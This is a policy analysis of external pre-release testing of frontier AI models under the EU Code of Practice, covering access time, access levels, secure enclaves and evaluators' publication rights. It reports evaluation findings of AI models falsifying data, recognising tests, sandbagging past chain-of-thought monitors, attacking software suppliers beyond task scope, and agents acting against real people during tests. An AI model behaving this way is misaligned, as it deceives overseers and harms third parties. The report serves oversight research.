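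### How eight providers compared in November 2025

The Future of Life Institute compared one model from each of eight providers with Appendices 3.4 and 3.5 of the Code. It drew on system cards, technical reports, other company publications and a survey it sent to the companies. The table gives the longest period of continuous access any external evaluator had before release, and the deepest access any of them received.

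| Provider and model | Signed the Code? | Longest access | Deepest access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Yes | Not given | Access through an API (a programming interface) |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Yes | More than 2 weeks, up to 3 | Helpful-only or base version |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | More than 3 weeks, up to 5 | Ordinary version with safety filters off |
| xAI, Grok-4 | Yes | More than 5 weeks | Helpful-only or base version |
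| Z.ai, GLM-4.6 | No | Not given | Helpful-only or base version |
| Meta, Llama 4 | No | No external testing mentioned | – |
| DeepSeek, R1 | No | No external testing mentioned | – |
| Alibaba, Qwen3-Max | No | No external testing mentioned | – |

A base version of a model has not yet had safety training, so for these purposes it is similar to a helpful-only version.

OpenAI's longest period of access for GPT-5 was shorter than the four weeks in the Code's example, xAI's was longer, and Google's could have been shorter or longer. A company's other evaluators may have had much less time. If a biosecurity group had five weeks with Grok-4 and a cybersecurity group had three days, the table would show only the five weeks, even though the Code's commitments apply to each risk separately.

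None of the companies reported giving an external evaluator activations, gradients or the ability to fine-tune a model. Evaluators who receive a version without filters or safety training still see only its outputs. The absence of such reports is fairly strong evidence that black-box access was customary in 2025, though following custom is not enough to meet the elicitation standard in Appendix 3.2.

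The comparison is less useful for showing who broke the Code. Four of the eight providers have not signed it. Google and xAI have, but they released Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-4 early enough that Article 111 gives them until August 2027 to comply with the Act. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 are the only models in the table that came from signatories and were subject to the Act's duties from the day of release.

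The evidence is also uneven. The entries for xAI and Z.ai rest entirely on the companies' survey answers. Google and xAI did not name their evaluators, so journalists and researchers can't ask the evaluators whether the description is accurate. The Future of Life Institute found no mention of external testing for Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba, though some may have taken place.

Some details are awkward for the companies even if the survey answers are accurate. Google's external evaluators chose their own methods, but Google's staff then rated how severe the findings were and wrote the reports. It is unclear whether this leaves the evaluators free to reach their own conclusions, as the Code requires. OpenAI had nine named evaluators for GPT-5, far more than any other company disclosed, but one of them was the AI red team at Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI. Microsoft has an interest in how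 well OpenAI's models sell, though it does not depend on OpenAI as a small testing firm might.

OpenAI also gave its testers early versions of GPT-5, followed by the final candidates for launch. This seems a good approach, because testing a version closer to the final one gives more relevant results but leaves fewer days before release. An evaluator can build and debug its tests on an early version, then only has to rerun them on the final one.

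### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) contains the results of several external evaluators, who received quite different things.

| Evaluator | What it tested | Version | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Deception and sabotage | Near-final version | Three days, two of them with visible chain of thought |
| AISI | Attacks outside the permitted scope, sabotage of safety research, and how easily people could monitor the model | Not specified | "Limited", with no number of days |
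| SecureBio | Biological capabilities and refusals | Pre-release version, helpful-only version and two configurations with safeguards | Not given |
| Irregular | Hacking | Not specified | Not given |
| Gray Swan | Resistance to malicious instructions hidden in web pages, files and other content | Version with safeguards on | Not given |

Apollo's three days are the only precise figure, and they are far below the Code's 20 business days. On the two days when Apollo could see the chain of thought, it also had high-throughput access, so it could run many tests quickly. This mattered in one simulated research task, where Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17%). Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had done so in 36 of 100. With only 100 runs of Astra, Apollo would have had about an 84% chance of seeing no falsification.

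Astra's reasoning contained signs that it recognised the test in 41.1% of samples at one of its higher reasoning settings and 50.6% at the highest. Because of this and the short testing period, Apollo believed that the low rates of misbehaviour did not provide substantial evidence about whether the model was aligned or misaligned. This caveat was stronger than the one it gave for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Apollo found a large improvement on one task but cautioned readers not to conclude much from it.

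Apollo also lacked access to GPT-5.6 Sol's chain of thought, so it had to compare Astra's test awareness with that of the older GPT-5.5 (27.7% at the same reasoning setting). Evaluators usually want to know whether a new model is worse than the one it replaces, which requires comparable access to both. The Code asks signatories to share past evaluation results as appropriate but doesn't mention access to earlier models.

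OpenAI gives no reason for the length of Apollo's test. After its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, OpenAI encrypted copies of Astra, tightened access to them and paused any work that did not meet the new rules. These controls may have delayed outside testers, but a company can plan for such delays by starting earlier or moving the release date. OpenAI could also argue that Apollo was mostly rerunning established tests, which would justify a shorter period under the Code. However, Apollo weakens that argument by naming the testing period as a reason it could conclude so little.

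AISI had enough time for two groups of tests, one of which checked whether Astra stayed within the limits of a task. In simulated hacking exercises where internet access appeared to be available by accident, Astra sometimes attacked the suppliers of open-source software, although nobody had asked it to. It did so in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 runs when they ruled it out more explicitly. No real systems were at risk. Astra often considered that its surroundings might be simulated, and AISI could not yet tell how far this explained the attacks. AISI was still running follow-up experiments when OpenAI published the card. On 28 September, AISI published a post on its new evaluation, in which Astra carried out such attacks more often than previous OpenAI models.

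The other group concerned monitoring, which developers hope will catch a model that misbehaves. AISI found that Astra could solve much harder mathematics problems than GPT-5.6 Sol without writing down any reasoning. It estimated that Astra could manage problems that take 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for Sol. A model that needs less written reasoning leaves less for people to check. However, AISI could not complete tests in which Astra worked as an agent, and it made no claims about how easy the model is to monitor overall. It attributed the lack of depth to limited testing time.

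AISI also warned that the 30.9-minute figure might be too high because the model could have seen the problems during training. The card does not say whether AISI asked OpenAI to check the training data.

OpenAI's own tests give another reason to doubt short evaluations that rely on reading a model's reasoning. When OpenAI staff told Astra to underperform on a test of dangerous knowledge and hide it, a monitor that read the chain of thought caught less than 11% of the answers Astra got wrong on purpose, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI's other tests suggest that Astra is better behaved than its predecessor, but its chain of thought was less useful to evaluators.

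### What testers saw without the safeguards

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes several layers of protection in the version of Astra that customers use: training that makes the model refuse harmful requests, classifiers that detect dangerous activity, and later checks that identify abusers. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also describes a system that monitors the model for misaligned behaviour whenever it uses tools.

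In one of OpenAI's own biology tests, Astra answered 63% of the 60 questions correctly. The score rose to 90% when OpenAI counted refusals and deliberately incomplete answers as correct. An evaluator with only the ordinary version would not know how many of the 16 questions behind that gap the model could have answered.

SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, tested GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's production classifiers switched off and also tested a helpful-only version. When the helpful-only version tried to rebuild biological AI models from scientific papers, it reached 83% of published performance, compared with 69% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On a test of evading biosecurity screening, it scored 0.728, almost the same as the 0.726 for the helpful-only version of Sol. It also produced the first answer to earn full marks on both of that test's criteria, although SecureBio's experts doubted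 it would be practical.

OpenAI does not report how the released version did on these two tests, so the results can't show exactly how much the safeguards hold back. They show that the underlying model had improved at one task and barely changed at the other.

The hacking results are harder to interpret. The security company Irregular found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the success rate on the easy challenges rose from 14% to 63%. However, Irregular saw no successful attacks on systems with all their defences in place.

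OpenAI's own experts had Astra attack a widely used browser with help from up to 64 copies of itself and no expert guidance. It broke into a version that lacked some of the usual protections after 29 hours, and into the official release after another 12. It also took over the core of a hardened operating system within 12 hours. OpenAI concluded that Astra was the first of its models to reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its safety framework.

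The targets were different, so this doesn't prove that Irregular had too little time or computing power. But the browser test alone took 41 hours of running time, over half of a three-day period like Apollo's. AISI has found that raising the limits on computing power changes the capability its tests measure, according to the summary of a 2026 post on its site. An external evaluator who can't run a model for two days without interruption would probably miss the results that mattered most for OpenAI's own assessment.

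AISI has more freedom than most evaluators. In its account of an incident during tests in July 2026, AISI said it can switch off developers' cyber classifiers because it is a trusted testing partner. It also gave the models access to the open internet, since a real attacker would have it. The public does not get the models without classifiers or under these testing conditions.

On 28 July, AISI's security monitoring detected data leaving one of its testing systems through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Agents under test had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. In October, AISI described security changes to its testing environment and published an investigation into why Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had carried out an unsanctioned supply-chain attack.

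A well-funded government institute with experienced staff had lost control of an evaluation, so a company could reasonably ask smaller evaluators to prove they can contain a model without safeguards before they receive it. This is consistent with the Code, which requires external evaluators to have appropriate security protocols. But the incident would be a poor reason to give evaluators less time, because setting up a secure environment takes days and evaluators in a hurry are more likely to make mistakes.

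### Models that AISI reportedly did not get

On 22 September 2026, three weeks after Astra's release, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* cites a Politico report that the White House had asked both companies not to share these models with AISI until US authorities had tested them. Neither company had responded to ITPro by publication. Anthropic had withheld Claude Mythos 5.1 from AISI earlier that month.

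A senior US official told Politico that this had been US policy for every new frontier model. AISI tested Astra before release, as its director told a parliamentary committee, so if the official is right, foreign testers must sometimes get time after the American ones. That could limit their testing to the last few days before a launch.

The Code does not entitle AISI or any other particular evaluator to model access. Anthropic and OpenAI could meet their commitments by using other qualified evaluators, and a US government institute would probably count as independent. GPT-6 Sol and Luna might also qualify for the exemption for similarly safe models if OpenAI can show that they are no riskier than Astra. A government request is not an exemption. If a company had no qualified external evaluator because it had agreed to such a request, it would have to show that one of the two exemptions applied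 or admit that it had not kept its commitment.

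## How deep access should go: the proposal for three access levels

No public account shows that an outside evaluator of Claude Sonnet 4.5 or GPT-6 Astra saw the model's activations or gradients, or fine-tuned it. Whether they should have had this access depends on what counts as "appropriate" access, which the Code defines loosely. In January 2026 Jacob Charnock and four co-authors proposed a more concrete answer in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. They drew on public reports by companies and evaluators, existing standards, research on open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) and discussions with experts. They ran no experiments, so evidence that deeper access changes results has to come from other work.

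### Model access, information and time

Charnock and colleagues treat access as three things that a company can vary separately: access to the model, information about it, and time.

The proposal uses the familiar labels black-box, grey-box and white-box for model access, but its boundary between grey-box and white-box is unusual. Fine-tuning a model on the evaluator's own examples counts as grey-box, and fine-tuning counts as white-box only if the evaluator can use a custom loss function. The loss function is the quantity that training tries to reduce. In ordinary fine-tuning, it falls as the model gets better at imitating the examples. An evaluator who can write a new one could, for instance, penalise refusals directly while keeping the model's other behaviour close to the original.

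Information covers the training data, how the company deploys the model, its internal tests and its safeguards. The proposal describes minimal, substantial and comprehensive disclosure for each. Minimal disclosure of internal tests can be just a yes-or-no statement. OpenAI, for example, once told METR, a non-profit evaluator, that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's own. Such a statement takes a company almost no effort and gives the evaluator very little to check.

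According to the proposal, evaluators with three weeks or less can usually find only obvious problems, because they have to rely on public benchmarks and existing prompts. A longer period lets them build new tests and repeat failed ones. But besides causing delay, it may mean they test something rather different from what customers get, because a model may change a lot in the 20 business days before release.

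The three dimensions affect each other. A thousand pages of internal test reports are of little use to an evaluator with four days. Deeper access can partly make up for a short testing period, since some internal measurements give a precise answer from fewer runs. But the proposal doesn't treat any one kind of access as a full replacement for another. A backdoor, which is a hidden trigger that makes a model behave differently, may be very hard to find by prompting, even for an evaluator who has the whole training dataset.

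### What each level contains

The authors combine these dimensions into three access levels. Each higher level includes everything in the levels below it.

| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | Queries before release, checkpoints (copies saved during training), helpful-only version, chain of thought, ability to switch safety filters off | Fine-tuning on the evaluator's data, choice of sampling method, log-probabilities, the filters' responses | Activations, gradients and logits, fine-tuning with a custom loss function, direct access to the filters |
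| Training data | Excluded topics, topics with both legitimate and harmful uses, model specification, subjects covered in safety training | Nothing | Detailed contents and how the company selected them |
| Deployment | System prompt, tools and permissions | Non-public tool configurations, sampling settings | Design of the scaffolding around the model |
| Internal tests | Short statements about results, including conflicting ones | Detailed description of methods | Full reports and transcripts |
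| Safeguards | List of safeguards, design and performance of the filters | Nothing | Filter thresholds, safety training data, rules on staff access |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Matching standard in the Code | Best practice | State of the art | More innovative processes |

The proposal suggests AL1 for minor updates and for new models that pose little systemic risk, and AL2 for releases with a significant jump in capabilities. AL3 might suit a step change in capabilities, a release decision that depends on the evaluation's results, or a case where technical tools can protect the company's secrets. A company can also mix levels, for example by giving AL2 access to the model and AL1 information about it.

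The proposal's descriptions of the access levels don't always match what the levels include. It describes AL1 as allowing too little time to design or repeat tests, yet gives it the same 20 business days as AL2. It calls AL2 "grey-box" but leaves out the activations and logits that it lists under grey-box access elsewhere. An evaluator with AL2 access therefore couldn't check the model's activations for signs that it recognises a test.

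### How well the levels match the Code

The match between the access levels and the Code's three standards is the authors' reading, not the AI Office's. They acknowledge that they relied on public information about current access, that the Code is open to interpretation, and that following best practice or the state of the art may not be enough to comply.

AL1 is hard to call "best practice". Its black-box access is based on what companies have described doing, but the helpful-only version and the chain of thought are inferred from the Code's rules on research after release, and the 20 days from Appendix 3.4. Together these go well beyond what several evaluators have received. AISI's test of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Apollo's test of GPT-6 Astra were both too short to reach AL1. AL1 is too generous if best practice means what companies usually do, and if it means what the Code says, it isn't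 clear why AL1 should stop at the model's outputs.

AL3 covers activations, gradients and logits. The proposal places it beyond the state of the art because no external evaluator had tried white-box access on a closed model. But Appendix 3.4 of the Code lists all three among the things that evaluation teams receive "as appropriate". It would be strange for the Code to include them if they were only for experiments beyond the state of the art.

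The disagreement is mostly about whose practice counts as the state of the art. The Code's definition includes research as well as governance, and researchers already use white-box methods on open models. Charnock and colleagues focus more on the access companies have given outsiders. They could reply that a method isn't at the forefront of governance until someone has shown that it works on a company's confidential model. That reply is somewhat persuasive for security arrangements, but less so for the elicitation standard in Appendix 3.2, which concerns the testers' methods, because a company's refusal to allow a method shouldn't make it count as less advanced.

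AL2 is the best-supported level as a description of the state of the art. Customers could already fine-tune GPT-4o through Microsoft's Azure service, though AL2 would let evaluators do it without filters on their data. OpenAI and Anthropic have also given AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, several versions of their safety classifiers, along with design details, known vulnerabilities and classifier scores. The proposal's claim that no company seems to have given evaluators more than 20 business days is less secure, because xAI told the Future of Life Institute that an evaluator had access to Grok-4 for more than five weeks.

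### What deeper access has revealed

The simplest gain comes from output probabilities. A test score is uncertain partly because the evaluator chose some questions and not others, and partly because the model might answer the same question differently on another try. An evaluator who can read the probability of the correct answer removes the uncertainty from repeated tries. With *n* questions and *k* tries at each, the variance of the average score is:

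Var(*p*)/*n* + mean of *p*(1 − *p*)/(*nk*)

Here *p* is the model's probability of answering a given question correctly. Suppose a test has 200 questions, with *p* = 0.9 for half of them and 0.3 for the rest. With one try per question, the standard error (the typical size of the error) is about 3.5 percentage points. If the evaluator can read *p* directly, the second term, which comes from the randomness of single tries, disappears and the standard error falls to 2.1 points. The evaluator would need about 533 questions to get the same precision from single tries.

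A black-box tester can get most of the variance reduction that log-probabilities offer by asking each question ten times, which brings the standard error down to 2.3 points. Log-probabilities are therefore most useful when queries are slow or limited, or when the behaviour is very rare. They help much less with long tasks, because an evaluator can read the probability of answering "B", but no single number in the output gives the probability that a model will break into a network over eight hours. Charnock and colleagues cite other work for the variance reduction and do not say how large it is.

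Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) provide more striking evidence on fine-tuning in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. They used eight "unlearning" methods to suppress knowledge of hazardous biology in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta. This gave them 65 models, including one that other researchers had released. They then tried to recover the knowledge with five attacks that changed only the prompt and six that changed the model's parameters or activations.

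The original model answered 70% of the hazardous-biology questions correctly. The most successful unlearning method lowered the score to 26%, about what guessing among four options would achieve. The best prompt attack raised it only to 28%, but the best tampering attack raised it to 66%. An evaluator with black-box access would have concluded that the knowledge was gone, although someone with access to the parameters could recover nearly all of it.

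| Unlearning method | After unlearning | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| Erasure of language memory | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Random misdirection | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| Tamper attack resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% |

Tamper attack resistance held up best, but it left a model that struggled to write fluently. Fine-tuning could undo the state-of-the-art unlearning methods within 16 steps, where a step is one small update to the parameters. Some of the attacks trained the model on biology papers, but relearning the answers is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the attacks took so few steps and the scores mostly returned to their original level without exceeding it.

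These results matter most for models that criminals could steal or download. They may also be useful for models that people can reach only through an interface, although the 28% figure might seem more relevant there. Che and colleagues found that the success of several tampering attacks correlated with the success of prompt attacks, and that fine-tuning attacks generally did better than the best prompt attack. Fine-tuning could therefore give evaluators a cautious estimate of what a future jailbreak (a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards) might draw out. The main limitation is that the model tested has eight billion parameters and is far less capable than current frontier models.

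The second body of evidence concerns sandbagging. In the UK AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection*, one of the institute's teams, the red team, trained five models. Some underperformed on purpose in certain tests, and the others were decoys. Another of its teams, the blue team, tried ten methods to tell them apart.

Reading transcripts and asking models to confess failed almost completely, partly because the red team had trained the sandbagging models to imitate weaker ones closely. Probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations, worked fairly well at first but became less reliable once the red team added distracting behaviour, such as switching languages. Fine-tuning on a single correct example from the test restored full performance in every sandbagging model.

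That last method is better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it, because honest models sometimes improved too. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, the paper behind the post, recommends that developers use it anyway in the short term. The red team used a kind of password to build in the underperformance, and the AI Security Institute notes that a model that had to reason about when to underperform might be easier to catch. But OpenAI found that a monitor missed most of Astra's deliberate errors, which is a reason not to rely on catching models this way.

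Deeper access would have helped less with Apollo's main problem in testing Sonnet 4.5 and Astra, which was that the models might have behaved well only because they recognised the tests. Fine-tuning a model on an example of a solved task shows what it can do, but fine-tuning it on an example of honest behaviour would just make it more honest. Probes might have helped Apollo look for suspicions the models didn't voice, but they are less reliable than fine-tuning. The case for deeper access is therefore stronger for measuring what a model can do than for judging how it will choose to behave.

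Access to checkpoints may help more with behaviour. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes Apollo's study of copies of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a training run that had no safety training. In one scenario about breaking a promise, a late copy sided with the grader against the developer's preferences 87% of the time, compared with 40% for an earlier copy. Apollo argues that a tendency to scheme could appear during training and become hidden before the final version, the only one outsiders normally test. It wants evaluators to have access to checkpoints, then training data, and then the company's records of how it responded to warning signs.

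Several of these researchers have an interest in the conclusion. Stephen Casper co-wrote both the access-level proposal and the tampering study. Alejandro Tlaie also co-wrote the proposal, and he and Farrell wrote the 2025 paper arguing for deeper-than-black-box evaluation. Apollo intends to carry out the training assessments it recommends. These interests don't make the measurements wrong, and AISI reached a similar view of black-box methods in its contest. But nobody has yet published a test of a frontier model in which an external evaluator with full white-box access found something it had missed without that access.

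### What companies risk by giving it

Output probabilities can reveal a model's hidden dimension, which is part of its design. The hidden dimension is the length of the internal list of numbers that a language model converts, in its last step, into a score for every piece of text in its vocabulary. Suppose the hidden dimension is 4,096 and the vocabulary has 100,000 entries. Every list of 100,000 scores comes from the same linear transformation of 4,096 numbers, so the lists can vary in only 4,096 independent ways. An evaluator who collects the full lists for 5,000 prompts can count those ways with standard linear algebra. Using log-probabilities instead of scores adds at most one to the count.

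A competitor could use the hidden dimension to estimate a model's size. This would hurt a company that keeps the figure secret, but it wouldn't let anyone copy the model. The company could make the calculation harder by showing only the probabilities an evaluator needs, such as those of four answer options. White-box access carries a more serious risk. Charnock and colleagues cite research in which attackers used the kind of information it exposes to recover internal parameters, and sometimes weights.

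A helpful-only version creates a different problem, since a malicious evaluator could use it to plan a cyber-attack. Evaluators can also cause harm unintentionally, as AISI found in July 2026 when agents under test acted against real people and organisations. Evaluators' records are sensitive too, because a list of the prompts and fine-tuning examples that defeated a company's safeguards would help others defeat them.

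Evaluators who work for several companies might carry know-how between them, even without copying a document, because they can't forget how one developer builds its scaffolding when they visit the next. This is hard to avoid with so few specialists. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes a private sector with a small number of organisations, such as METR, Apollo, SecureBio and Irregular. Apollo also sees an advantage in working across companies, since it lets an outside team build up expertise in detecting scheming, which no single developer has much commercial reason to do.

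Deeper access also takes up staff time. Engineers have to set up secure accounts, review requests and answer questions, often in the weeks before a launch, when they are busiest. Charnock and colleagues suggest that companies appoint a liaison and follow common standards to spend less time negotiating. Standards would probably help, but a liaison mostly moves the work to one person.

The companies also tend to give outside tests a smaller role than the proposal does. The *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, the large developers' industry body, presents such tests as a complement to internal assessments "in appropriate contexts". OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes them as additional evidence for claims about capabilities and safeguards. An evaluator who only has to confirm a company's result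 needs less access than one who has to look for something the company missed.

### Interfaces, site visits and secure enclaves

The usual reply to the security argument is to provide a controlled interface. The parameters stay on the company's servers, and the evaluator sends instructions such as "fine-tune on these 300 examples" or "return the activations from this layer". The company can limit each account to what its user needs, close it automatically when the test ends and log who did what. However, a signatory needs the evaluator's permission to store the test inputs and outputs.

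For more sensitive work, evaluators can work on the company's premises. In August 2026, after OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI and reconstructed the agents' message board from about 1,300 transcripts, according to MINT Research. Their agreement with OpenAI excluded the question of how the behaviour had arisen in training. The visit showed that a company can let outsiders work with very sensitive records at short notice, but it was an investigation after an incident, and the agreed scope limited it more than security technology did.

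A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer whose contents even the machine's owner can't read. In principle, a company can put its model inside, an evaluator can add its test questions, and both can check in advance which code will run. When Anthropic and AISI tried this in 2024, they used GPT-2, an old public model, and part of a public dataset. The calculation took just over a minute.

The first test with confidential material on both sides came in August 2026. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind let outsiders test a Gemini model without showing them its parameters or seeing their prompts. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) used unreleased prompts from the industry group MLCommons, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own. The non-profit OpenMined supplied the software,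 which required both sides to approve the code before it ran. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* identifies the model as Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

The pilot had several limits, which MINT Research sets out from the technical report:

- The model ran on a single chip, while larger models need many, and the developers name clusters of chips as their next milestone.
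- Google kept some of its own code in the system, so the evaluators couldn't inspect all of it.
- Google's services signed and checked the proof that the enclave was genuine, so the evaluators still had to trust Google to some extent.
- The extra computing cost was under 5%, by the chip maker's measurements, but the legal agreements and code reviews took a lot of work.

Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was also a cheap, fast model that had been on sale for a year. The pilot gave the evaluators more secrecy but little more depth of access, since they sent prompts and graded the answers as a black-box tester would. An enclave could run approved code that reads activations, which would make AL3 much easier for companies to accept, but nobody has shown this with a large unreleased model. For now, enclaves are most useful for protecting evaluators' questions, for example in a government test of hacking or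 bioweapons knowledge.

### AEF-1 and the evaluators' own conditions

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of testing organisations, has also set out what evaluators need in a standard called *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations* (AEF-1). *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) cites a first version updated on 4 December 2025. METR staff contributed to the standard, according to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025), as did SecureBio.

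The standard calls for "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated" and does not set graded access levels. It recommends giving evaluators system prompts, training information, the company's earlier results and known vulnerabilities where relevant, as well as fine-tuning access if customers will be able to fine-tune the model. Access therefore depends on what is being tested, which is arguably closer to the Code's approach than three fixed levels are. The weakness is that "sufficient" is about as open to interpretation as "appropriate".

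AEF-1 adds a requirement that evaluators say when their access fell short. SecureBio applies the standard by asking for copies of the model without safety filters or safety training, and for a version close to the one customers will use. It discloses which versions it tested and for how long, and states in its public report if the access was inadequate. It never accepts funding that depends on the results. OpenAI's system card for Astra doesn't give the length of SecureBio's test, so a separate report under these rules would supply it.

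AEF-1 binds the organisations that adopt it and puts no duty on AI companies. An evaluator could refuse to work on worse terms, but a company could then hire a less strict evaluator who met the Code's requirements for expertise and independence.

### A minor update and a large jump

Suppose a signatory retrains its current model slightly to give shorter answers and replaces one of its safety filters. If the updated model qualifies as a similarly safe model, the signatory needs no outside test. The new filter might prevent the model from qualifying for biological risks, so the signatory gives a biosecurity group AL1 access.

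The group reruns its 200 questions on the helpful-only version. The old model scored 60% and the new one scores 62%. Because the questions are the same, only the model's variation between tries matters. With ten tries per question and the probabilities from the earlier example, the standard error of the difference is about 1.2 points, so the result could easily be chance. With 40 tries per question, the standard error falls to 0.6 points, and the group can be fairly confident that the score has risen a little. AL2 access would let it read the difference directly, but here 8,000 queries and a high rate limit are enough. The group then switches the new filter on and off to see what it blocks. The company could reasonably argue for fewer than 20 days because the group is reusing old tests.

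Suppose the company's next flagship model solves 60% of a set of hacking tasks, and its predecessor solved 15%. Charnock's scheme suggests AL2 for this model. The evaluator can spend four days setting up, five measuring the basic score, five fine-tuning the model on a few solved tasks and testing it on the rest, three attacking the safety filters while seeing the filters' scores, and three analysing the results. This takes all 20 business days, and Apollo's three days would not be enough to finish the setup.

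If fine-tuning raises the score from 60% to 80%, the evaluator can't immediately tell whether the model was hiding its ability or learned from the examples. If the company also gives access to the older model, the evaluator can fine-tune that model in the same way and compare the gains. Either way, the company should base its decision on the 80% score, since someone who stole the parameters could do the same training.

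AL3 would let the evaluator add probes for signs of deliberate underperformance and use gradients to search for prompts that defeat the safeguards. The proposal is least clear about when a company should grant this access. It suggests AL3 for a large jump when the decision to release depends on the evaluation. But under the Code, a signatory can release a model only after finding its risks acceptable, and outside tests are part of that assessment. Taken literally, the condition would therefore put almost every flagship model in AL3, which the proposal describes as experimental.

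## Who decides what an evaluator publishes before release: METR and OpenAI

An evaluator with deep access and plenty of time may still not be free to publish its findings, because the contract that gives it access usually restricts publication too. The best public evidence of how this works comes from METR, a non-profit evaluator that has described several of its agreements with OpenAI in some detail. According to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, it has evaluated OpenAI's models in partnership with the company since GPT-4 in 2023 and takes no payment for this work.

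### What the Code promises about evaluators' reports

Under Measure 7.4 of the Code, a signatory includes in its Model Report any available reports from the external evaluators who tested the model, as far as existing confidentiality obligations, including commercial ones, allow. It does this in a way that lets the evaluators keep control over the publication of their findings. Including a report doesn't mean the signatory endorses it.

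The wording on control mainly limits what the signatory can do with a report it already has, rather than giving the evaluator a right to publish. For example, a company shouldn't use its Model Report as a reason to release an evaluator's unfinished draft. The wording doesn't restore control over publication to an evaluator who has already signed it away.

The contract also largely determines what counts as confidential. If an evaluator finds that a model can break into a hospital's network, and the contract treats all test results as the company's confidential information, the company could leave the evaluator's report out of the Model Report and still plausibly claim to have followed Measure 7.4. The company would still have to include the relevant results and explain how external input affected its decision to release the model, so the AI Office would probably learn of the finding, but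 in the company's words.

The AI Office could object that a company undermines the Measure by demanding a veto over publication and then relying on it. Signatories have agreed to interpret the Code in light of its purpose, which supports this argument. They also recognise, in the European Commission's text, that confidentiality obligations are preserved "to the extent required by Union law". EU law protects trade secrets, but it doesn't require a company to treat an evaluator's conclusions as secret. Even so, this argument concerns how far a company can restrict an evaluator, and it wouldn't give the evaluator an enforceable right.

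The Model Report goes to the AI Office, which must keep it confidential under Article 78 of the Act. Under Measure 10.2, signatories publish a summarised version only if and as far as necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks. They can remove anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information, and they need not publish a summary for a similarly safe model. The signatory makes the first judgement on each of these points. A summary could therefore follow the Code without mentioning that an evaluator disagreed with the company.

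For research on models already on the market, the Code lets a signatory delay publication by at most 30 business days, but it sets no such limit for testing before release.

### METR's terms for GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, and METR published its evaluation the same day. METR had access to the model's reasoning, which it used to check whether GPT-5 was deliberately underperforming. OpenAI also answered an "assurance checklist", a set of questions about things METR couldn't test for itself. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the answers made METR more confident that its results weren't misleading.

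The Future of Life Institute found that no external evaluator of GPT-5 had more than three weeks of continuous access before release. It also reported that evaluators who tested the model before release did so under a non-disclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish, so METR needed approval for its GPT-5 report. Evaluators who independently tested the released model could publish without approval. OpenAI made the final decision on what its system card included about the external tests, but it let evaluators check its summaries for factual accuracy.

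Lucas Sato, who works at METR, later listed on the forum LessWrong what METR had left out of its report:

- further details of the assurance checklist and its specific wording
- some longer extracts from the model's reasoning
- some context about an interim report that METR gave OpenAI on 1 August, six days before the release

He said that none of these omissions affected METR's conclusions. But the extracts and the checklist were part of the evidence for those conclusions, so outsiders were less able to check them. They could see that METR found the company's answers reassuring, but not exactly what the company had said.

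### A two-week test with a bug in the model

METR's next report on an OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, came out in November 2025. Unusually, it includes an account, with dates, of METR's access to the model, which shows how much can go wrong in a short test.

METR received an early version on 4 November and a second one on 7 November. OpenAI told METR on 11 November that the second version was final. The next day, OpenAI said that a bug might have affected that version and that METR should ideally rerun its tests. METR sent OpenAI a draft of its report on 14 November, eight weekdays after it first got access. The report uses results collected after the bug warning, except where it refers to the early version (METR).

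METR could read the model's reasoning only through a connection that allowed OpenAI to retain data. Under Appendix 3.5 of the Code, OpenAI would have needed METR's express permission to store the tests, and METR doesn't say whether it gave permission. METR analysed 81 transcripts with visible reasoning and called this sample very limited.

OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve METR's report. METR had an informal understanding that they would check it for confidential information and not judge its conclusions about safety. METR did not change its conclusions or tone because of the review. However, OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, and METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

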